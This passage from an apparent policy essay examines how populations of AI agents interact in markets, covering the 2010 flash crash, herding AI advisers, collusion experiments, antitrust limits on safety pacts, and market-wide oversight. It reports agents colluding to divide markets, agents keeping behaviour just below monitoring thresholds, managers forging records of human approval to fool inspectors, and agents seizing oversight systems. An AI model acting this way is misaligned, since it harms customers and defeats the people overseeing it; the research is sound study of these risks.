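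Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

In these cases, customers lost out because of their own agents' faults. A reviewer who compared an agent's purchase with the other offers would soon notice the pattern. If most customers' agents kept this habit, restaurants might invest in faster replies instead of better food, and someone reviewing a single purchase could not see that. But the restaurants in the simulation could not change in this way, so this danger is still a guess. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may no longer have the habit.

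A market's rules can affect its results even when its agents stay the same. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under several sets of rules, and the results varied even though the agents' costs and preferences stayed the same. When the agents bargained in pairs, prices were close to the competitive level, but many mutually beneficial deals never took place.

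In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) let 100 agents run a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and in some cases owned businesses. The researchers tracked every rupee in 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

When tourists arrived at twelve times the lowest rate, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money. Total wages rose by only 3%, a difference that could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of items. In a separate test, 20 agents each received a gift of 5,000 rupees and spent 3–4% of it over 13 simulated days. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

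The falling wage share resembles the early signs described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the cause seems to be inertia. Agents set a price about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions, and the simulation's design also made menu prices slow to change. No owner forced wages down or overcharged the tourists. This is modest evidence against the faster versions of the Production Web, in which companies take every profitable opportunity. The evidence is limited because using a different model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, with median wealth falling 23%. The agents also had no human principals, so the simulation doesn't test how well agents serve them.

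The order of agents' wealth changed more in longer runs. After two simulated weeks, it was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. After 12 weeks the correlation was 0.83, and in the only 26-week run it was 0.75. Someone who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the distribution of wealth was fixed. Short tests of an AI economy could miss slow losses for the same reason.

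### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case from a real market predates language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events.

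1. Worries about Greek government debt had pushed prices down all day. In the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, the total value of offers to buy had fallen by more than half since the morning.
2. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. The program aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
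3. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. Trading volume rose although few lasting buyers had arrived, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster.
4. The price fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then the offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.
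5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.
6. Meanwhile, traders who bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares had carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms' systems stopped trading because prices had moved so far. With few real offers left, some shares changed hands at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

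The feedback occurs in the third step. Suppose 20,000 contracts are traded in a minute, and the program sells 1,800. If high-frequency traders then trade the same contracts among themselves three times as often, volume rises to 60,000 and the program sells 5,400, although nobody new wants to own them.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined transaction records from 6 May and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. On 6 May, as on the earlier days, they did not hold large positions for long. This counts against the idea that their programs malfunctioned.

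Better oversight of the fund company's program would probably have helped. The program followed its instructions, but a careful reviewer would have asked for a price limit. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours. Individual oversight would probably have helped less at the other firms. A reviewer at a high-frequency trading firm would have approved its limit on holdings, and a reviewer elsewhere would have approved a system that stopped trading when prices looked wrong. When many firms followed such rules at once, almost no buyers were left. Several of the firms' own clients lost money, as did outside investors who happened to sell at the bottom.

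Deception may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with manipulating the E-Mini by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed. A check on his software's orders could have caught this, but Sarao owned the software and had no reason to want it checked.

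US regulators and exchanges then introduced rules of both kinds.

| Measure | Applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule, 2010 | Single firms | Brokers must check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange |
| Ban on stub quotes, 2010 | Single firms | Market makers may no longer post token offers far from the current price |
| Pauses in single shares, 2010, then price bands from 2013 | Whole market | Exchanges block trades too far from a share's recent price and pause trading if it stays at the limit |
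| Lower thresholds for general halts, 2013 | Whole market | Trading in all shares stops if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%, and ends for the day at 20% |
| Consolidated audit trail, adopted 2012 | Whole market | Regulators can trace orders across firms and exchanges |

The Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed the market access rule before the crash, so the rule was not purely a response to it. The market-wide rules have had mixed results. General trading halts on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, gave traders time to reassess. But on 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and some traders found it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

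### AI advisers that sell together

Language models could bring the same problem to ordinary savers. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned of a "market meltdown" if many AI agents responded to a shock in the same way at once. She was concerned that firms might train their agents in similar ways on similar data (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The agents could then turn a small fall into a large one before anyone had time to step in.

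Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested a version of this idea with a mathematical model of AI wealth management. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, adjusts the client's investments and reduces risk when prices become volatile or losses grow. The agents in the model are sets of equations based on data about real markets and AI use. Kohli first calculated how many independent investors a very large number of such clients amounts to:

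*N* = 1 / {(1 − *h*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*]}.

Here *H* is the chance that two clients use the same AI provider, which Kohli put at 0.66 from data on chatbot use. *ρ* is the share of a model's changing views that all the providers' models have in common, set at 0.48. *h* is the share that depends on the individual client, which Kohli assumed to be 0.4. The result is about 2.0, so millions of clients would have opinions as varied as those of two independent people. Even if clients were spread over a great many providers, the number would only rise to about 3.5.

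This seems to support Breeden's warning, but in the model, similar opinions mostly led agents to move money from one share to another, which crowded particular shares without bringing down the whole market. Large market-wide sales came instead from automatic rules for reducing risk, which many agents triggered at the same time. When agents managed 5% of the market, their own trading lowered prices by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The same advice caused about one and a half to two times as much damage in bad periods when it was delivered continuously as when advisers reviewed clients once a month on different days.

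Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. If they had managed 10% of the market, the 2020 crash would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The slower fall of 2008 would not have been deeper, because the agents sold early and began to buy again before the lowest point. Giving agents different risk thresholds, slowing their execution and limiting their total share of trading together reduced the worst selling by 63%. Using more AI providers made almost no difference to market-wide selling, but it limited the harm one faulty provider could cause.

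A reviewer of a single client's agent would approve its risk rule, since a cautious client wants to sell when markets become dangerous. But the reviewer could not tell from one account how many other agents would sell at the same threshold. The clients are among those who lose from this selling, because the combined measures left them no worse off, and slightly better off in the main version of the model. Other shareholders are exposed to the same price falls.

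It is less certain how alike real AI agents would be. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a test of herding that finance professionals had taken earlier. Each participant received private information and saw what others had chosen. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they herded less. But when guided to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in situations where doing so was profitable. A bank would probably give its agents similar guidance, which makes the first result less reassuring.

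Trading programs may also profit at other investors' expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found that speculators using Q-learning could sustain profits above the competitive level, much as the pricing programs did. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer work involving Dou and Goldstein, in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The speculators' owners would gain from this, so their reviewers would have as little reason to object as the merchants who benefited from high prices.

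### Who lost, and whether checks on each system would have been enough

| Case | Who lost | Would good checks on each system have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted too early in the restaurant market | Owners: the customers whose agents chose badly | Yes |
| Flash crash | Owners and outside investors | Partly: a price limit would have restrained the largest seller, but not the other firms |
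| AI advisers that sell together | Owners and outside investors | No: each risk rule looks sensible alone |
| False claims in *Moloch's Bargain* | Outsiders: buyers, voters and readers | Yes, if the owner wanted to correct them |
| Open price-fixing in the vending business | Outsiders: customers | Yes |
| High prices without an agreement | Outsiders: customers | No: each owner benefits |

The town does not fit this table because its agents had no principals, and because the workers' wages stayed flat while the businesses took in more money.

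The two cases marked "no" have different causes. A merchant's reviewer can see the high price but has no reason to lower it. An investor's reviewer would want to prevent a crash but can't see the other accounts, and changing her own client's rule would hardly affect the market. Better oversight of individual agents would solve neither problem, and an agent that was better at pursuing profit might make the high prices more stable.

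We don't yet have evidence of either case from language models in a real market. The pricing results come from laboratory markets with very few sellers, and the effect nearly vanished with five. The selling result comes from a simulation, although the 2010 flash crash shows that ordinary trading rules can combine in a similar way. An exchange stopped that crash by pausing trading, which it could do because it saw orders from every firm and had the power to interrupt them all.

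## What would have to be overseen besides the individual systems?

Most markets have no overseer comparable to a stock exchange. Nobody saw all forty firms' orders leave the foundry, and nobody could have told the ten firms' managers to keep their human checks. Researchers and governments have proposed overseeing agreements between principals, the rules of the markets where agents meet, the values that developers train into agents, and the behaviour of whole populations of agents.

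### Agreements that AI helps to negotiate and check

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues urged AI researchers to study how machines could help people cooperate. They divided the necessary abilities into understanding other parties, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions that support cooperation.

The main problem for the owners of the ten firms is that none can rely on the other nine to keep a promise. An AI inspector could help because it can read far more than a person can, and the firms can delete it afterwards. The owners might run it on a sealed computer, give it every manager's log, and let it report only whether a person approved each firm's major decisions. No firm would learn another's prices or plans.

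Accurate inspection also protects honest firms. Suppose an inspector catches a breach with probability *p* and wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability *f*. A firm that drops its checks gains 2 (in millions of dollars a year, as before), but its chance of paying the penalty *S* rises from *f* to *p*, so it keeps its checks only if (*p* − *f*)*S* exceeds 2. If the inspector catches a quarter of breaches and wrongly accuses a tenth of honest firms, the penalty has to exceed 13.3, and each honest firm loses about 1.3 a year to false accusations. If the inspector catches 90% of breaches and wrongly accuses 1% of honest firms, a penalty of 2.3 is enough, and each honest firm loses about 0.02 a year.

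Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Tessler and colleagues had an AI system draft joint statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about public policy. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But no participant stood to gain by breaking the agreement.

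Bargaining through AI may also favour whoever has the better agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect agents to negotiate so often that these advantages could add up.

Dafoe and colleagues recognised that better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Ten sellers could use the same sealed inspector to enforce a price-fixing agreement. Competition authorities therefore have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals, even when the stated purpose is safety.

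### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing firms agreed to keep their human checks, their work would be slower and probably more expensive, so their customers might sue.

Four subscribers have already brought a similar case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They sued six days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging AI companies to slow down together for the sake of safety. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies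 agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Any firm that asks whether a safety agreement is legal may therefore create evidence against itself.

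According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own. This is close to the view that individual oversight is enough. However, the complaint cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the staff were right about that pressure, slowing down alone, which the plaintiffs accept, is the option that leaves a firm worst off in the ten-firm example.

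Some senators tried to exempt AI companies from antitrust law through a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

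Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed official guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence, and the expert doubted that the law allows officials to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

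Antitrust law may leave more room for other kinds of cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives AI companies several ways to work together on safety. Guidance could plausibly make it legally safe for firms to share test results or inspection methods. But the ten firms need a promise to act more slowly, which is harder to defend. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same rule on every firm, so that the firms would not have to agree on anything.

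### A charge on acting fast

In the ten-firm example, a government could charge each firm that drops its checks, which would work like the penalty in an enforceable agreement. A firm gains a net 2 by dropping its checks, so if the charge is above 2, all ten managers keep them and no firm pays.

Real firms would not all gain the same amount. Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the harm a firm does to everyone else, called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. In the example, a firm that drops its checks costs the owners of the other nine firms 9 in total. The table shows what a faithful manager would do under different charges.

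| Net gain to a firm's own owners from acting fast | Charge of 2.5 | Charge of 9 | Charge of 15 | Best for all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keeps the checks | Keeps the checks | Keeps the checks | Keep the checks |
| 4 | Acts fast | Keeps the checks | Keeps the checks | Keep the checks |
| 11 | Acts fast | Acts fast | Keeps the checks | Act fast |

Only the charge of 9 gives the right answer in every row. To set that charge, the government has to know how much the owners value being able to follow and correct the industry, and no price or survey records this.

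The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed a way round this difficulty in 1971, when writing about pollution. A government chooses an acceptable standard through politics, sets a charge and raises it until firms meet the standard. A legislature could decide, for instance, that people must be able to explain and reverse 95% of an industry's major decisions. It would not have to put a dollar value on human control, though it could still choose a standard that was too strict or too lax.

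This method can close a coordination gap, but it does little for a measurement gap. Somebody must notice a value before a legislature can set a standard for it, and few legislatures would think to count the machinists a foundry trains. The town's residents are more likely to notice, so whoever sets the charge needs a way to hear from them. Firms would also have a reason to meet the standard only on paper, perhaps by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

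### Markets designed for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes markets where AI agents trade with each other faster than people can follow. The researchers call these sandbox economies and focus mostly on how easily trouble can spread between such a market and the human economy. For example, agents might use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash among the agents would then do less immediate damage to people's savings.

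Tomašev and colleagues expect a much less protected agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene. No single party can separate the agent economy from the human one, because how separate they are depends on what everybody does. Building a safer market is therefore also a collective-action problem. A firm that lets its agents trade freely could gain business from firms that keep theirs inside the protected market.

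They also propose giving every user's agent an equal budget of the agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. If two people want the same holiday flat, one person's agent could give way in return for credit to spend on something its user wants more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed auctions with equal budgets as a test of fairness. The outcome passes the test if nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own.

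Equal budgets would help a machinist who cannot outbid a shareholder with ordinary money. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need to be represented in some other way. Future apprentices would have no agents either. The proposal covers only resources sold inside the agent market, so it would leave out the foundry's role in its town.

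The same group's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different worry, that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first emerge from a network of narrower agents. For instance, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assemble a report that none of them could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do.

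One proposal would protect people with market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would have permanent identities tied to legal owners, so that investigators could trace harm to someone responsible. Before taking on high-risk tasks, they would put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found them negligent or malicious. Agents would also pay for certain side effects, such as making a shared database slower and less accurate by filling it with repetitive material. The fee would be high for adding text that was 95% duplicate and low for adding something new.

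This fee is practical because a program can measure repetition. The researchers acknowledge that other side effects would need their own measures. Their scheme is therefore more convincing for harm that agents do to one another's work than for something like the loss of a foundry.

They also argue that several layers of protection would be robust if they failed for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one danger in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will miss only one danger in 10,000. If every layer relies on the same AI model to recognise danger, all four could miss the same tenth of dangers. Many of the measures do not yet exist in a usable form, so it is too early to say which figure is closer to the truth.

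### A ban that failed and fines that worked

Researchers have tested one proposal of this kind, the governance graph that Pierucci and colleagues recommend. It is a public document that lists an agent's possible standings (such as active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves the agent between them, and how it can regain good standing.

To test it, Pierucci and colleagues simulated a market in which two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Earlier research had found that agents in this market tend to divide it, with each firm dominating one product. The researchers compared three arrangements and ran each 90 times.

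| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against dividing the market | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in each agent's instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

In the third arrangement, a program monitored public data on output and market share. It warned firms that seemed to be dividing the market, then fined them between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum fine of $200. This reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and it seemed to increase collusion when both firms used GPT-5 mini. Their average score, on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, was 2.93 without a rule and 3.60 with the ban.

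The result suggests that a rule with consequences affects AI agents much more than a rule without them. The ban was a weak form of individual oversight because nobody checked whether the agents obeyed it. A determined reviewer could have done better, but the firms' owners profited from collusion and had no reason to employ one without the fines.

However, the program fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid looking as though they had divided the market. Profits were 16% lower than in the arrangement without a rule, but fines account for some of that difference, so it doesn't measure how much customers gained. The market also had only two firms, and the program always knew the true output of both.

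### Agents that consider outsiders

Fines can restrain an agent that cares only about its owner's profits. Developers could also train agents to give some weight to other people's interests, as the impartial managers did in the ten-firm example.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly addresses this. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. It also asks Claude to weigh how severe a potential harm would be and how many people it would affect. Because many people send Claude similar requests, Anthropic asks it to treat its answers as policies more than as single choices. A purchasing agent that treated its orders this way might ask what would happen if every agent in its position left the foundry, which none of the forty directors had reason to ask.

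OpenAI took a narrower approach in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which it has since revised. It required models to limit the side effects of their actions and tell the user about them, but not to pursue goals of their own beyond their instructions, and specifically not to act as enforcers of morality. There is a good case for this limit, since people find it hard to predict or correct an agent that acts on its own idea of the public interest.

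Neither company's rules clearly require a manager to keep the checks in the ten-firm example. To keep them, the manager would have to refuse a lawful instruction worth $2 million a year to its owners because following it would do $1 million of harm to each of nine other groups. A developer that trained its agents to refuse would be making a business decision for its customers, and many of them would object.

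A few developers supply most of the leading models, which might make shared restraint easier. Suppose one developer supplies the managers of six of the ten firms. If all six act fast, each gains 3 and loses 6, so each ends up 3 worse off than if all six had kept their checks, whatever the other four firms do. The developer could therefore make its customers better off as a group by building in restraint. But each customer could gain 2 by switching to an agent without the restraint. If developers agreed with one another to offer only restrained agents, they might face another antitrust lawsuit.

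Relying on a few developers also makes shared errors more likely. If each manager has a 1% chance of a serious error in a given month, ten managers with independent flaws would almost never all fail in the same month, but ten copies of one model with the same flaw would all fail in one month out of a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but an industry can cope with one failed firm much more easily than ten at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this danger "monoculture collapse".

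Using models from different developers probably protects an industry better against accidental errors than against behaviour that is profitable for every agent, such as collusion. In the market experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, firms that used different models colluded about as much as firms that used the same one.

### Testing and monitoring whole populations

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the ways groups of agents can fail into three kinds. Agents may fail to coordinate although they want the same thing, like the two agents that settled on the worse file format. They may come into conflict because they want different things, like the ten managers. Or they may collude, cooperating when they should not, like the sellers that keep prices high. The paper also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. According to the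 summary by Pierucci and colleagues, these include unequal information, commitments that nobody can trust, and competition that selects for certain kinds of agent.

This classification helps testers decide what to look for. A test for collusion needs agents that would gain by cooperating, while a test for conflict needs agents whose owners want different things. The other agents in a test must also be able to change their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues point out that customers, rivals and regulators respond when a system improves, whereas an ordinary benchmark stays the same.

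Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend testing a system in simulations first, then using data from real operation and having people try to make it fail, while increasing the possible harm only gradually. Their advice is for an organisation that controls all the agents. When the agents have many owners, somebody else has to require the tests. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, could refuse entry to agents that did badly in a simulation of that marketplace.

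Who can control the risks depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share an environment with agreed rules, or agents may meet on public networks where nobody has overall authority. As control becomes more divided, the organisation that deploys an agent can do less about the risks on its own. The forty purchasing agents are in the third situation, and their owners have no common rules. The foundry's closure is the kind of failure that Reid and colleagues describe as beyond any single organisation's controls.

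A simulation could have predicted that closure if it had included forty purchasing agents, suppliers that could go bankrupt, and a count of the apprentices each supplier trained. Testers would have counted the apprentices only if they already knew that the apprentices mattered. But any such test would show the foundry closing, which might prompt someone to ask what else the town would lose.

Monitoring real markets has a similar limit, and agents may also adapt to the monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold that triggers an intervention. They recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do. The governance graph, by contrast, is public, so that firms know what will happen if they break a rule. A regulator has to choose between the two approaches, because a secret rule is harder for agents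 to evade but easier for officials to abuse.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern a single model or system. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. Providers of the most capable ones must also test them and reduce "systemic risks", a term that includes serious harm to society as a whole. The code of practice for these providers lists a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of such risks. A provider therefore has some duty to consider interactions, but only those involving its own model.

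The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. After sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

These rules would do little for the foundry or the ten firms, because software that buys castings or manages a parts supplier is not normally on the high-risk list. A provider that sees only its own system's records would also have trouble analysing a whole market. Competition law forbids sellers to agree on prices, but it generally does not forbid them to arrive at high prices separately, as the pricing agents did. No provider, deployer or marketplace has a general duty under the Act to find out what everybody's agents are doing together.

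### The danger of a powerful overseer

An overseer that can read every firm's logs and suspend any firm's agents would itself be dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take control of the central parts of the scheme they propose and disable its protections or use them against others. A government that controlled the overseer could suspend its opponents' agents as easily as dangerous ones. A faulty update to a shared inspection system could also halt thousands of firms.

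Central direction can also be less effective. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a traffic control study by Geffner and colleagues (2025), in which planners who controlled most of the vehicles could not devise a plan that was both worthwhile for every participant and able to withstand competition. The study found that some competition was necessary for the best overall result. Europe's top antitrust official has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

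These objections apply more strongly to an overseer that makes decisions for firms than to one with narrow powers. A stock exchange, for example, can pause trading but cannot choose who owns which shares. An inspector that reports one fact about each firm is much less dangerous than one that keeps all their logs. Governments could also divide the work among several bodies, though firms would then have to satisfy all of them, and a slow harm might not be any one body's responsibility.

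### Honest reports to people who are not the principal

Almost every measure depends on information from individual systems. An inspector needs accurate logs to tell who dropped their checks, and a government needs the same information to impose a charge. Some overseers can rely on public results, as the program in the market experiment did, but outside a simulation, firms often report those results themselves.

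False records sharply raise the penalty needed for enforcement. The accurate inspector in the ten-firm example catches 90% of breaches and wrongly accuses 1% of honest firms. If managers that drop their checks can forge convincing records of human approval 80% of the time, the inspector catches only 18% of breaches, and the penalty has to exceed 11.8 instead of about 2.2.

Better individual oversight would not necessarily prevent this. It ensures that a manager is honest with its own principal, but a principal who wants to avoid a penalty may be happy for the manager to deceive an inspector. A reviewer who works for the same firm might approve the forged record. Overseers of a whole market therefore need agents to be honest with people they do not work for. Anthropic already asks this of Claude. Such honesty demands much less than giving outsiders' interests equal weight, because an agent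 can report truthfully that it acted fast and still serve its owner in every other way.
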